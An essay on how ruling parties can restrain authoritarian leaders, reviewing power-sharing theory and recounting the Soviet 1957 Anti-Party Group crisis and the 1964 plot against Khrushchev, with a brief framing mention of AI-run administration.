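# Ruling parties as a check on one-man rule, and whether AI-run administration would weaken it

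## How a ruling party can restrain its own leader

In an authoritarian state, the ruling party is the organization through which a leader or a small group governs, and voters have no realistic way to remove it. *The Organizational Weapon* (Meng 2016) counted 141 autocratic states between 1946 and 2010, 86 percent of which maintained a ruling party. Many of these parties were little more than the leader's following, but in some, senior members also limited the leader. They shared the top posts with him, set terms or retirement ages, and on rare occasions voted him out. The best-known examples are the Soviet Union after Stalin's death in 1953, China between Mao's death in 1976 and the rise of Xi Jinping, Vietnam, and Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which ruled for close to seventy years and changed the president every six. In each case the check came from other members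 of the ruling group, who had their own reasons to oppose one-man rule, rather than from voters or judges.

Ruling-party institutionalization is the degree to which a ruling party works by its own rules, posts and procedures, whoever leads it. Personalization is the shift of decisions, appointments and control of force from the ruling group to one leader. Parties that have resisted personalization have mostly relied on collective leadership, in which a small committee shares the top posts and decides together, and on term rules, which are written or customary limits on how long, or to what age, someone may hold a post. Both need office-holders who will stop or remove a leader who breaks the rules, and how far these officials can restrain him depends on what he needs from them. The same dependence is behind a recent worry about AI-run administration, in which AI systems do most of the reporting,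 drafting, deciding and supervising that officials now do.

### A promise that no court will enforce

If a dictator breaks a promise to share decisions and posts with his senior colleagues, they have no independent court to turn to, because he appoints the judges. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik starts from two facts about dictatorships: no independent authority can enforce agreements among the powerful, and violence is always available as a last resort for settling disputes. The dictator is in danger too, since insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who, by Svolik's count, lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

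*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) models the difficulty as a game between a dictator, whose office is worth O, and one potential rival. The rival first chooses whether to build a conspiracy or work within the existing institutions. The dictator then decides whether to make a concession worth t, and the rival decides whether to rebel. A rival who has stayed loyal has no means of overthrowing the dictator, so the dictator keeps O if he concedes nothing and only O − t if he makes the concession. He therefore concedes nothing. The rival can foresee this, so loyalty is worth zero to him.

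If the rival has conspired, at a cost c, his network brings him a fraction f of the value of the office, O, even without a rebellion. Rebelling costs him a further r and gives him a chance v of taking the whole office, so he rebels when vO − r is larger than fO. The concession t does not affect this choice because he already has it by then, so an immediate payment does not deter a rival who is strong enough to win.

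An example with invented numbers shows the waste. Suppose the office is worth 100, and the rival loses 10 by conspiring and another 10 by rebelling. A quiet conspiracy gains him 15 percent of the office, and a rebellion has a 40 percent chance of winning all of it. Loyalty brings him 0, conspiracy alone brings 15 − 10 = 5, and conspiracy followed by rebellion brings 40 − 20 = 20 on average. He therefore rebels, and the dictator can expect at most 60, less his losses in the fighting. Both men would do better if the dictator gave the rival posts worth 30, leaving himself 70, and the only obstacle is convincing the rival that he would keep them.

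Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, define a ruler as sharing power only if he hands out spoils and also shifts power so that taking the spoils back would hurt him. Saudi citizens who receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics get spoils but no means of holding the king to the bargain. A defense minister with his own direct line to the generals does have such means, but he could also use them to stage a coup, so a ruler may prefer to share nothing. Meng and colleagues point to a "Catch-22" with written institutions, which seem a safer way to commit. Where institutions are weak, a ruler can easily shut down the legislature or override the term limit, and everyone knows it, so his promise to respect them reassures nobody.

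### From the cell to the Politburo, and back

The ruling parties of the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam share a design that the Soviet party developed first. Party members formed a cell in any factory, school or hospital where at least three of them worked. Committees for districts, cities, provinces and republics stood above the cells, each headed by a party secretary. Every few years delegates met in a congress, which elected the Central Committee, a body of some hundreds of senior officials. The Central Committee formally elected the party's top leaders, including the Politburo (called the Presidium in the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1966), a small committee that led the party between Central Committee meetings, and the Secretariat, which ran the party's staff under a General Secretary. Under the doctrine of "democratic centralism", members debated an issue only until the center had decided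 it, and then voted as the center wished.

Appointments worked in the opposite direction from elections, giving the General Secretary influence over the Central Committee. A cadre is an official whose career the ruling party manages, which in a communist state includes nearly everyone in an important post, from factory managers to generals. According to ICPP (1980), a comparative survey of political parties, the party rules gave the Central Committee the job of selecting and placing executive cadres between congresses. In practice the Secretariat did this work, and the General Secretary ran the Secretariat. People sat on the Central Committee mainly because of the jobs they held, so whoever filled those jobs largely determined who sat on the committee.

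In the usual account of what historians call the "circular flow of power", Stalin appointed the party secretaries and gave them security of tenure, and in return they voted for him at party congresses (Harris 2009, *Stalin as General Secretary*). Their votes allowed him to remove his rivals. If this exchange always worked, no Central Committee would ever dismiss a General Secretary, and a communist party would have little power to restrain its leader.

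Harris himself doubts that appointments secured votes so reliably. From the late 1970s some historians questioned whether Stalin could count on the personal loyalty of the officials he had appointed, and evidence from the Soviet archives has since strengthened their case. The appointment power could also be slow to use. *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship* records that under Khrushchev, expelling even a local secretary took months of maneuvers and excuses. Officials trade their votes for security, so a leader who starts to threaten that security gives his own appointees a motive to vote against him.

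### What a party adds

Magaloni argues that a dictator accepts a ruling party because it makes his promises to colleagues believable. When he lets the party fill offices, he gives up the power to reward and punish each colleague as he pleases. A colleague who gets nothing this year can then expect a governorship or a ministry later, and will stay loyal as long as that expectation is worth more to him than a plot. This works only if the party actually controls access to the posts and delivers them, and if people expect the party to last. Regular succession extends the deal to the most dangerous colleagues, the ones who could plausibly lead. In Mexico, they could wait for their turn at the presidency instead of scheming to kill the president.

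The deal also limits purges. In the example above, the rival prefers posts worth 30 to a rebellion worth 20. If he thinks there is an even chance that the dictator will purge him before he collects, the posts are worth 15 to him, and he goes back to plotting. A leader can therefore purge some people, but not so many that the others decide to rebel. Magaloni acknowledges that she does not explain how credible parties arise. This is a large gap, because a ruler needs a working party before he can use it to restrain himself.

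Svolik is more concerned with what the leader's colleagues can see. Secrecy surrounds the top of a dictatorship, and an aspiring autocrat can take power in small steps, none clearly worth a rebellion, until his colleagues can no longer stop him. An earlier paper, *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009), models this problem. A ruler owes his allies a share of the benefits of governing, which are larger in good years than in bad ones. An ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the year was bad or the ruler cheated him, so he may rebel against an honest ruler or tolerate a dishonest one. A politburo that meets on fixed dates, under known rules about who attends and how it decides, gives the allies regular information about the government. It also gives them a clear warning sign if the meetings stop.

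Institutions that keep a ruler's allies informed help restrain him only while those allies are strong enough to act on what they learn. In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler holds a share λ of all power in the country and needs a share κ to stay in office. If λ is 30 percent and κ is 50, he must recruit allies who hold the missing 20. If λ grows past κ, he can govern alone, the threat of rebellion disappears, and Boix and Svolik expect him to drop the institutions. They tested this statistically on legislatures, so for parties the argument rests more heavily on their histories of Mexico and the Soviet Politburo. Svolik's book calls a regime a contested autocracy while the leader's colleagues can still check him, and an established autocracy once they cannot. Stalin moved from the first to the second, an outcome Svolik regards as rare but recurring in every kind of dictatorship.

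Officials who see a leader's breach may still not punish it, because each has to guess what the others will do, and a rebellion that too few join ends badly for those who joined. According to a review by Meng and colleagues, Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer (2011) are among the scholars who think institutions matter because they let members communicate and so coordinate a punishment. The review illustrates this with a model by Roger Myerson, in which a ruler needs agents to fight for him but is tempted not to pay them afterwards. If the agents can talk to one another in a court or council, cheating one of them amounts to cheating all of them, and the ruler, knowing this, pays. The equivalent in a party is a meeting where provincial secretaries can share what they know.

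Boix and Svolik dispute this, arguing that with stakes so high, shared expectations are unlikely to decide whether a rebellion happens. They think it depends on the distribution of power and on what each ally gains from the current leader. If communication matters most, a leader can protect himself by keeping officials apart, even when they are jointly strong. If the balance of power matters most, he gains much more by taking away their troops, budgets and provinces than by breaking up their meetings. Neither side denies that a man acting alone usually loses, or that each official is tempted to leave the risk to the others.

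A party's origin may matter as much as its procedures. Meng and colleagues cite Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2018) among the researchers who distinguish parties by origin. A party that existed before the regime took power has its own base, while a party founded by a sitting president is typically his instrument. Unity also helps a party restrain its leader, because he has to bargain with a single organized body but can make a deal with one quarreling faction against another. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine offer a related explanation for why regimes founded in rebellion last. During a long war the leader must delegate control to his commanders, and the habit of sharing power with them carries over into peacetime.

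Meng's dissertation points the other way, at least for Africa. She compared independence parties in 34 countries and found that those that had fought a liberation war were, on most dimensions, no more institutionalized than those that had lobbied peacefully. War produced popular leaders who had already consolidated their authority when they took office, so they had no reason to accept rules. She concludes more generally that only weak leaders, who face a serious risk of removal, accept limits on their power. If she is right, the rules date from a time when the leader was weak, and they are tested once he no longer feels weak.

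Meng's measure of a strong party is the simplest of the four accounts to apply. She counts a party as strong if it can function without its leader, and the plainest evidence is that it outlives him. In *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (2019), she found that most ruling parties between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the founding leader's death or departure. But a party can outlive a leader it did not restrain, as the Soviet party outlived Stalin by almost four decades.

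### Powerful parties that do not restrain anyone

A large or feared party cannot necessarily check its leader. Zeng's *All Power to the Party!* distinguishes institutionalization, meaning stable rules that bind even the leader, from dominance, meaning the party's strength relative to the bureaucracy, the army and other groups. The Cambodian People's Party is highly dominant. It controls the civil service and most television stations, but it developed no institutions that could constrain Hun Sen, who subdued his rivals inside the party and built a bodyguard unit answerable only to him. Mexico's PRI was nearly the opposite. It had strong norms about succession and was very effective at turning out voters, but it had little influence over the president's decisions while he was in office. Frelimo in Mozambique scores high on both institutionalization and dominance, and Chad's Patriotic Salvation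 Movement scores low on both.

A regime's long life also does not prove that anyone restrained its leader. Reuter (2021), in *Why Do Ruling Parties Extend Authoritarian Rule?*, used expert ratings of 207 autocratic ruling parties to compare two explanations for their survival. Local branches and ties to social organizations had the stronger and more consistent link with survival. Collective control over nominations was also linked with survival, but not in every version of the analysis. Meng found no link in African data between institutionalization and how long a regime lasted. A party may last because it has local branches throughout the country, even if its senior members cannot restrain its leader.

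Reuter also warns that formal rules are not a reliable guide to real constraints, which can exist without a written rule. Scholars of the Soviet Union and China disagree sharply over how much the rules counted. Graeme Gill's *Bridling Dictators: Rules and Authoritarian Politics* argues that rules govern the leadership of dictatorships in general, including these two. Joseph Torigian, whose work Engelsberg Ideas discusses in *Stalin, Mao and turbulent transitions in authoritarian regimes*, concludes that neither party ever truly institutionalized its politics. He cites Deng Xiaoping, China's leader after Mao, who insisted that a collective leadership needs a "core" and decided himself who that was.

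Examining how a particular rule would have worked on the day a leader broke it is therefore more useful than judging whether rules matter in general. Five questions cover most of that examination.

1. Is the rule clear enough for a breach to be obvious? "No president serves a second term" leaves nothing to interpret. "The leadership decides collectively" leaves a great deal, and a leader can hollow it out for years without a single identifiable violation.

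2. Which body may judge the breach? If the Politburo and the Central Committee both claim the right, a leader who loses in one can appeal to the other.

3. Do that body's members owe their posts to the leader? This is the circular flow of power again, and the answer depends on how long they have held their posts and how easily he could take them away, as well as on who appointed them.

4. Can they confer without his knowledge? Officials who meet only when the leader calls them together, or who expect that someone is listening, may all want him gone and never find out that the others agree.

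5. Whom do the coercive agencies obey? These are the army, the security police and the leaders' bodyguards. A vote to remove a leader takes effect only if the men with guns accept the result, and a leader who commands them personally can arrest the voters before they vote.

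## The Soviet Central Committee saves Khrushchev, 1953–1957

When Stalin died in March 1953, the Soviet party still had all the bodies that could in principle have restrained him, but he had almost stopped convening them. Mark Kramer, who wrote a guide to the party's newly opened archives for the Cold War International History Project, counted six meetings of the Central Committee in Stalin's last twelve years, lasting ten days in all. Kramer thinks Stalin did this deliberately to weaken any body that might infringe on his personal power. Members had full-time jobs elsewhere, and at plenums, the meetings of the full committee, they approved what the Politburo had already decided. This practice continued under Khrushchev. The committee met more often, though never for more than fifteen days a year, and some resolutions drafted days before a plenum already stated that members had adopted them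 unanimously.

### Stalin's heirs arrest Beria

None of Stalin's colleagues could take his place alone, so they divided the posts. Georgy Malenkov became premier, the head of the government. He was also the leading party secretary for nine days before giving up that post. Vyacheslav Molotov returned to the Foreign Ministry, and Nikolai Bulganin took charge of the armed forces. Nikita Khrushchev was left with the Secretariat, which controlled party appointments, and in September he received the title of First Secretary. Lavrenty Beria took an enlarged Interior Ministry, which combined the ordinary and security police and had its own troops. The new leaders called this arrangement collective leadership, but Beria's ministry gave him the means to arrest the others.

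The party leaders moved first, arresting Beria in June 1953. Because he ran the Interior Ministry, which controlled the police, they turned to the army. According to Abramova (2013), in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, soldiers led by Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most celebrated Soviet commander of the Second World War, carried out the arrest. She argues that only the armed forces could match the Interior Ministry, whether or not Beria was really planning a coup, and that the arrest set a precedent, after which the leaders regarded the army as their main support in quarrels with one another.

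The Central Committee heard about Beria's arrest only after soldiers had made it. His rivals called a plenum in early July to persuade the members that they had acted on principle. Kramer describes the leaders outdoing one another in denouncing Beria for policies that they had proposed or backed a few months earlier. Molotov, for instance, had led the change of policy on Germany for which he now blamed Beria. The rank-and-file members went along obediently, and editors then altered the transcript to make Beria look worse. The leaders had him shot in December. The Central Committee enforced nothing in this case, since it met only to approve what had already been done.

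The next losers were treated more leniently. Malenkov was attacked at a plenum in January 1955 and lost the premiership to Bulganin, but he stayed in the Presidium. At another plenum that July, speakers denounced Molotov for opposing a reconciliation with Yugoslavia. Maksim Saburov, another Presidium member, compared Molotov's conduct to Beria's, which was a serious threat a year and a half after Beria's execution. Molotov lost the Foreign Ministry in 1956 but also kept his seat. This restraint was risky for Khrushchev, because the men he had defeated could still vote on his future.

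Khrushchev's support was strongest below the top leadership. Siegelbaum's *The Anti-Party Group* describes how Khrushchev used the power of appointment to build a network of loyal clients in the central party staff and the regions. In May 1957 he gave the regional party leaders a further reason to support him, a new law that abolished most of the industrial ministries in Moscow and moved their work to 107 regional economic councils. The law was another defeat for several of the old leaders, who held ministerial posts.

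They also feared exposure. In February 1956 Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed speech to the party congress, and that April he set up a commission to investigate the show trials of the 1930s. Molotov, who was deeply implicated, chaired it, but Khrushchev's nominees outnumbered him and his friends. Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, supplied the commission with documents from the files.

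### Four days in the Presidium

By June 1957 seven of the Presidium's eleven full members wanted Khrushchev out: Bulganin, Molotov, Malenkov, Saburov, Lazar Kaganovich, Mikhail Pervukhin and Kliment Voroshilov. Khrushchev could count on Anastas Mikoyan, Mikhail Suslov and Aleksei Kirichenko. He was much stronger among the seven candidate members, who could speak but not vote. His supporters there included Leonid Brezhnev, Zhukov, who was by now defense minister, and Ekaterina Furtseva, who ran the Moscow city party. Only one candidate member, Khrushchev's protégé Dmitri Shepilov, joined his opponents.

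Nobody took minutes of what followed. Historians rely on memoirs and on what participants told the Central Committee a few days later, and officials afterwards rewrote parts of that record. Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, and Abramova both compare the original shorthand record with the edited version, so their accounts are more detailed than most.

Khrushchev's opponents planned to remove him in one afternoon, on Tuesday, June 18, 1957. They badgered him into calling a Presidium meeting for four o'clock on the pretext of settling speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Suslov and Kirichenko were away, and Bulganin had let Zhukov go to military exercises 65 kilometers from Moscow. When the meeting opened, Malenkov proposed that they discuss Khrushchev's conduct with Bulganin in the chair. Six of the eight full members present voted in favor.

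The plan had already begun to leak. Brezhnev told the plenum that at a press conference just before the meeting, Mikoyan had whispered to Furtseva that the others were plotting something. Brezhnev asked her what to do, and she said they must get Zhukov. In the edited transcript, which Brezhnev himself worked on, they decide this together. Brown treats the original wording as evidence that Furtseva started the rescue. Abramova is more cautious, because Malenkov and Shepilov had telephoned Zhukov as well and the transcript does not show whose call brought him. Both sides were waiting for him. He drove back at 120 kilometers an hour, and in Brezhnev's first account, Brezhnev met him at the door and asked whose side he was on, since the decision would depend on it.

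Zhukov backed Khrushchev. He, Mikoyan, Furtseva and Brezhnev demanded that the whole Presidium assemble and that the question then go to the Central Committee, and Zhukov threatened that they would walk out if the others refused. Khrushchev would not resign on the Presidium's word, arguing that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. Bulganin and Khrushchev also had a diplomatic reception to attend at seven, and Bulganin put the meeting off to the next day.

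On Wednesday, June 19, with everyone back, the vote stood at seven to four against Khrushchev, so he needed two of the seven to change their minds. He and Mikoyan had spent part of the night trying to win over Bulganin, Voroshilov, Pervukhin and Saburov, without success. Their remaining hope was to keep people talking, so they insisted that every member and candidate member should speak without a time limit. Zhukov brought documents from the archives of the Supreme Court's military panel and of the Central Committee, and read out figures on the killings that Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich had approved under Stalin. Khrushchev's son later wrote that Zhukov also proposed arresting the plotters and that Furtseva agreed at once. Brown warns that the son imagined much of his reconstruction, so this exchange may not have happened.

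On Thursday, June 20, neither side could force a decision. The seven had a majority of the votes, but the candidates and party secretaries, who were also in the room, mostly supported Khrushchev. The seven then proposed abolishing the post of First Secretary. Zhukov agreed on condition that they consider making Khrushchev "secretary for general questions", a detail he left out of his memoirs.

Meanwhile Khrushchev's supporters were bringing in the Central Committee. Defense Ministry and KGB aircraft flew members to Moscow from as far away as Kyrgyzstan. Furtseva was well placed to gather members who already lived in the capital, because many belonged to her city organization. The older claim that she also held up the Presidium with a six-hour speech has weaker support, because it goes back to a 1962 book and no record of the speech survives.

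On Friday, June 21, a delegation asked to enter the meeting on behalf of 56 Central Committee members, so no member had to be the first to make the request alone. Nikolai Ignatov, a regional party chief, led the delegation with Marshal Ivan Konev, Zhukov's deputy. According to the CIA's *Khrushchev and the "Anti-Party Group"* (1962), which Brown cites, Serov let them through Kremlin security.

The seven were furious. Khrushchev told the plenum that they had cried "Shame!" and said they might find themselves surrounded by tanks next. He said he had told them to calm down, since the visitors were Central Committee members, not tanks. Two other speakers reported shouts that the visitors should be arrested, but, as Abramova explains, the seven had nobody to make the arrests. The interior minister owed his job to Khrushchev and had helped to document Malenkov's part in the terror. Serov knew that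 the seven meant to dismiss him once Khrushchev had gone. Zhukov had just come out against them. The seven gave way, and members of the Presidium went down to a hall where 86 members of the committee had assembled. The seven's last hope was a commission to work out a common position for the plenum, but those assembled refused to allow one.

### The plenum

The plenum opened on Saturday, June 22, and lasted a week. Some 60 people spoke and about 140 more submitted written speeches. Kramer found that this was the only plenum since the mid-1920s where the top leaders had not agreed on the result beforehand. He also thinks Khrushchev knew the committee would take his side.

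Historians disagree about how open the result still was by then. William Taubman, Khrushchev's biographer, calls the assembly an anticlimax. Brown charted the speaking order and thinks the situation was still volatile. Zhukov had to speak early because Khrushchev had few other senior defenders, and Suslov, who chaired the meeting, let the hall heckle Khrushchev's opponents and rushed them through their speeches. Khrushchev's son recalled his father worrying that Saburov and Pervukhin might yet win over some of the leading figures in Moscow. Both views may be right about different days. David Wolff, introducing the documents for the Cold War International History Project, thinks the outcome was uncertain before the opening, but that by the third day everyone could see that the army, the security police and the committee all supported Khrushchev.

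Zhukov spoke second, after Suslov's report, and repeated his evidence about the terror, so the men who had come to accuse Khrushchev spent the week defending themselves. On Monday Molotov tried to return to Khrushchev's record. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the CPSU CC Plenum* (1957), he objected to an interview in which Khrushchev had reduced world tension to relations between Moscow and Washington, and hecklers interrupted him at almost every line. Khrushchev accused Molotov of wanting to turn everything back so that he could take up the axe himself.

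The same day, Mikoyan said that the party leadership was in crisis. When voices from the hall denied it, he corrected himself and said he meant the Presidium. Averki Aristov, a party secretary, then told him that the Presidium "is not the leadership of our party" and that the Central Committee was. Mikoyan, who had sat in the Politburo under Stalin, agreed. The next evening the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the members that their committee was "the full master of the situation" (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Transcript of CPSU CC Plenum, Evening*, 1957).

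Gromyko's speech is also good evidence of what the members had to lose. He said that the old leaders lectured everyone in the hall as if they were adolescents, and warned that if the group had taken over, it would already have known how to make short work of cadres. Most people in the room were cadres themselves. Many had risen into posts that Stalin's purges had emptied, and they did not want those methods to return. Khrushchev had appointed a good number of them, but they did not support him only out of gratitude. They judged that their jobs, and perhaps their lives, were safer with him than with Molotov.

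The transcripts are imperfect evidence because the winners edited them. For instance, they removed more than three dozen of Zhukov's remarks, which made Khrushchev look less dependent on him. The heckling and applause may also have been partly planned, since Wolff suspects that Khrushchev's side picked some of the hecklers in advance.

### The rule and the marshal

On one reading of these events, the party's rules worked. A majority of seven in the Presidium voted to dismiss Khrushchev, but the Central Committee, which had elected him, claimed the decision for itself. The seven gave way because enough people believed that the Presidium's vote was not final.

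Joseph Torigian draws nearly the opposite lesson in his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022). He argues that prestige, old grudges, compromising material, ambiguous rules and ties to the army and political police decided the struggles after Stalin and Mao. Political scientists have often described communist parties instead as systems of exchange, in which the leader is whoever offers a defined group of officials the most popular policies or the best patronage. In *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, an interview with Kuo, Torigian gave June 1957 as a clear case for his argument. Seniority in the revolution counted for a great deal in both the Soviet and Chinese parties, and Molotov and Kaganovich had far more of it than Khrushchev. Khrushchev overcame this by collecting evidence of their crimes and giving it to Zhukov, who had enormous prestige and controlled the armed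 forces. In China, where the elders had been victims of the terror, they prevailed over Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng.

Several details support Torigian. The files worked as a weapon because only one side held them. Khrushchev admitted at the plenum that he too had voted to condemn innocent men, and pleaded that he had trusted those who told him they were guilty. Zhukov said that other former Politburo members shared the blame but had earned forgiveness by their candor. The rule was also ambiguous, as Torigian describes. Khrushchev's opponents accused him of building a personality cult and ignoring his colleagues, so they too could claim to be defending collective leadership, and they had a majority in the body that normally made every decision. Mikoyan thought that with two or three more hours the seven could have made a practically irreversible decision, so the Central Committee's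 right to decide was not much protection by itself.

Torigian also thinks that policy mattered little, but the evidence on this is less clear. Speakers at the plenum insisted that the group had a program. Dmitry Ustinov, who had run the arms industry for years, said in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of a CC CPSU Plenum* (1957) that it had a platform on agriculture and foreign policy. In an interview with CCP Watch, *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC* (2023), Torigian replies in effect that winners always say this, because a dispute over policy sounds better than a grudge. That is a fair warning about speeches, but it does not account for the regional councils, which moved real power from Moscow ministries to the provinces only weeks before provincial secretaries flew in to defend Khrushchev, who was responsible for the change.

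Zhukov exaggerated the part played by force, and Abramova traces how his story grew. In June he threatened to leave the meeting. By July he was telling party audiences that he had threatened to appeal to the people and the army. Participants at another plenum that October established that he had made no such threat in the Presidium, and his memoirs contain several more versions. Abramova concludes that he never intended to call on the troops, but she still considers the army the decisive factor because everyone in the room knew how much his support mattered.

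Khrushchev needed both the Central Committee's support and the help of Zhukov and Serov. If Zhukov and Serov had joined the seven, the aircraft would not have flown, the Kremlin guards would probably have turned the delegation away, and the Central Committee could not have used its right to decide. If the committee had been hostile to Khrushchev, calling it would have ended his leadership, and Zhukov could have saved him only by a coup, which Zhukov showed no sign of wanting. The committee's right to decide depended on the two men to enforce it, but it gave them a legitimate use for the aircraft. Torigian allows for something like this when he calls such contests "a knife fight with weird rules", in which leaders did not shoot one another at Politburo meetings and the winners went to great trouble to appear to have followed procedure.

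In 1957, however, the rule saved a leader from his colleagues. The seven were the officials best placed to stop Khrushchev from gathering more power, and several of them had objected to his doing so. He appealed over their heads to the Central Committee, a larger body whose members he had spent four years promoting through the circular flow of power. The committee was therefore useful to any leader who had a majority in it but dangerous to one who had lost it, which is why his opponents in October 1964 secured its support before moving against him.

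### Demotion instead of death

The plenum expelled Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich and Shepilov from the leading party bodies, and they lost their government posts. Furtseva had ended her speech by calling on members to cleanse the committee of them, in language Stalin could have used. Zhukov first wanted the matter settled inside the party without trials, but when the accused would not repent, he called unsuccessfully for criminal punishment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Anti-Party Group*, Molotov went to Mongolia as ambassador, Malenkov to a power station in northern Kazakhstan, Kaganovich to a potash works in Perm Province, and Shepilov to an economics institute in Kyrgyzstan.

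Nobody has a full explanation for the leniency. A trial for the crimes of the terror would have been awkward for several of the winners, who were implicated themselves. The leniency made losing less dangerous. In Beria's day, a man who lost a struggle in the Presidium could expect to die, which gave him strong reason to strike first or fight to the end.

Khrushchev also hid how close he had come to defeat. The decree of June 29, reproduced in Seventeen Moments' *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'* (1957), named only Malenkov, Kaganovich and Molotov in its title, and Bulganin stayed on as premier until 1958. If all seven had been listed, the public would have learned that most of the Presidium had wanted Khrushchev gone.

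Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium but kept the seat for only four months. That summer he repeatedly told audiences what he had done in June and that the armed forces stood ready to carry out the people's will. His colleagues also remembered his remark, during the scene with the delegation, that tanks would move only on his order. Mikoyan complained at the October plenum that tanks would apparently move when the defense minister said so, not when the Central Committee did. The plenum removed Zhukov from the Presidium and the Central Committee, and Rodion Malinovsky, a marshal more compliant with the party leaders, replaced him as defense minister. In March 1958 Khrushchev replaced Bulganin as premier and remained First Secretary, so one man again held the two offices that Stalin's heirs had separated five years before.

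## The removal of Khrushchev and the Brezhnev leadership, 1964–1982

The Central Committee that had rescued Khrushchev in 1957 dismissed him on October 14, 1964, in a single evening and without a debate. He had led both the party and the government for six and a half years, and he had chosen most of the men who turned on him. TIME's *A Hard Day's Night*, a press reconstruction from that autumn, counted seven of the eleven other Presidium members as his picks. They removed him largely because he had made their posts insecure, although the theory of the circular flow of power implies that appointees should protect the leader who chose them.

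### Officials who could not count on their jobs

*The Soviet Union under Brezhnev* describes a change in what officials wanted. In his 1956 speech against Stalin, Khrushchev had in effect promised them that they would not face another terror. By 1964 they also wanted secure careers, which his repeated reorganizations and transfers, the "leapfrogging of cadres", denied them.

Khrushchev had made some of this insecurity formal in October 1961, when the party congress adopted rules on compulsory turnover. At each regular election, newcomers had to make up at least a quarter of the Central Committee and the Presidium, a third of republic and provincial committees, and half of city and district committees. The quotas were thus highest for local officials, who had the least say in setting them. Presidium members could normally serve no more than three terms in a row, or about twelve years. A leader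 of exceptional authority could stay longer if three quarters of the voters agreed in a secret ballot, an exception that suited Khrushchev himself.

In November 1962 Khrushchev split the party apparatus, dividing the provincial committees into separate industrial and agricultural ones. He also abolished the rural district committees and replaced them with party committees attached to new farm administrations. Chotiner (1985), in *Dismantling an Innovation*, calls this the most fundamental reform of the Soviet political system since Stalin's Great Purges. A provincial first secretary, who had answered for everything in his territory, now ran either the farms or the factories, and a colleague of equal rank ran the other. According to the CIA memorandum *The Soviet Political Scene* (December 1964), Khrushchev forced the change through over considerable opposition from senior leaders.

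Not every official disliked the split. Chotiner read the Soviet press from the weeks before and after the new leaders reversed it, and found newspapers in Kazakhstan, Belorussia and Estonia still defending the wider economic role that local committees had gained. This evidence is indirect, since few officials would have openly criticized a Central Committee decision, but it suggests that some had enjoyed giving orders to factories. People on both sides worried about losing their jobs. Even the reversal raised fears of discontent among lower officials, who faced their second reshuffle in two years.

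In July 1964 Khrushchev proposed another reorganization, with a separate agency for each branch of farming, such as grain, meat or furs. Mlechin (2014), in *The October 1964 Plenum and the Fate of the Country*, points out that this scheme left party bodies no place in agriculture. He also tells a story from the Soviet ambassador to Norway, who overheard Khrushchev on a walk in Oslo asking two companions what they would think of having two parties, one for workers and one for peasants. The ambassador told Gromyko, who advised him not to repeat it. Mlechin writes popular history without source notes, so the accuracy of such details depends on the memoirs he used.

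The Presidium members were worried too, because Khrushchev had called a plenum for November and they had reason to expect personnel changes at it. There were also rumors that he would promote his son-in-law Aleksei Adzhubei, the editor of *Izvestia*, to the Secretariat. The CIA analysts were certain that this would have alarmed nearly every Presidium member. Their best guess was that the preparations for November, together with a speech Khrushchev gave on economic planning in September, convinced his opponents that they had to act then or lose their chance.

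### Recruiting without being reported

To avoid a repeat of 1957, Khrushchev's opponents first had to find out how the Central Committee's members would vote. Leonid Brezhnev, by now the second man in the party, and Nikolai Podgorny, a party secretary whom Khrushchev had promoted from Ukraine, sounded people out in private talks over several months. Nikolai Ignatov, who had led the pro-Khrushchev delegation in 1957, was now working against him. It is unclear when the talks began. Memorie.al, an Albanian history site, dates them to the spring and describes two circles, one around Brezhnev and the other around Aleksandr Shelepin, a former KGB chief, and his successor, Vladimir Semichastny.

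Any of the officials the plotters approached could have told Khrushchev. But someone reporting a plot would normally have gone to the KGB, whose chairman, Semichastny, was part of the conspiracy and could have ended it by telling Khrushchev. In the memorandum, CIA analysts inferred his involvement from the plot's success, since Khrushchev's control of the security police had looked as firm as ever and any move against him seemed bound to be discovered. They thought the KGB helped mostly by doing nothing, so that business went on as usual until the last moment. They could only guess at Semichastny's motives, which may have been resentment of Khrushchev's arbitrary rule or hope of a reward.

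The army was a separate problem because Khrushchev had made himself supreme commander, with a military council that advised him personally, and could have given orders directly to the troops. Malinovsky, the defense minister, owed him his post. A Soviet Ukrainian told an American traveler that Malinovsky had agreed to join only after hearing that Semichastny was in, and that the plotters had used the same tactic on Semichastny. The CIA's *Information of Possible Interest for Dissemination from Project AERODYNAMIC* (1965) passes this on as unconfirmed hearsay. It is at least plausible, because either man would have been in great danger acting alone. Semichastny does not seem to have relied on Malinovsky's word. According to Mlechin, he ordered military counterintelligence, above all in the Moscow district, to report even minor troop movements to him at once.

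### The warnings

Word of the plot leaked, but Khrushchev did not act on what he heard. RealClearHistory's *The Fall of Nikita Khrushchev* (2011) reports that some months before the removal, a woman telephoned his daughter Rada to say that her father's protégés were planning to overthrow him. Rada did not believe it, and the one person she told persuaded her not to worry.

The next warning, in early September, was much more specific. Vasily Galyukov, Ignatov's former chief of security, had been trying to reach Khrushchev all summer. He got access to a government telephone and called Khrushchev's son Sergei, who describes the conversation in *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall* (1988). When Sergei suggested calling Semichastny, Galyukov replied that Semichastny was an active participant in the plot, along with Shelepin and Podgorny.

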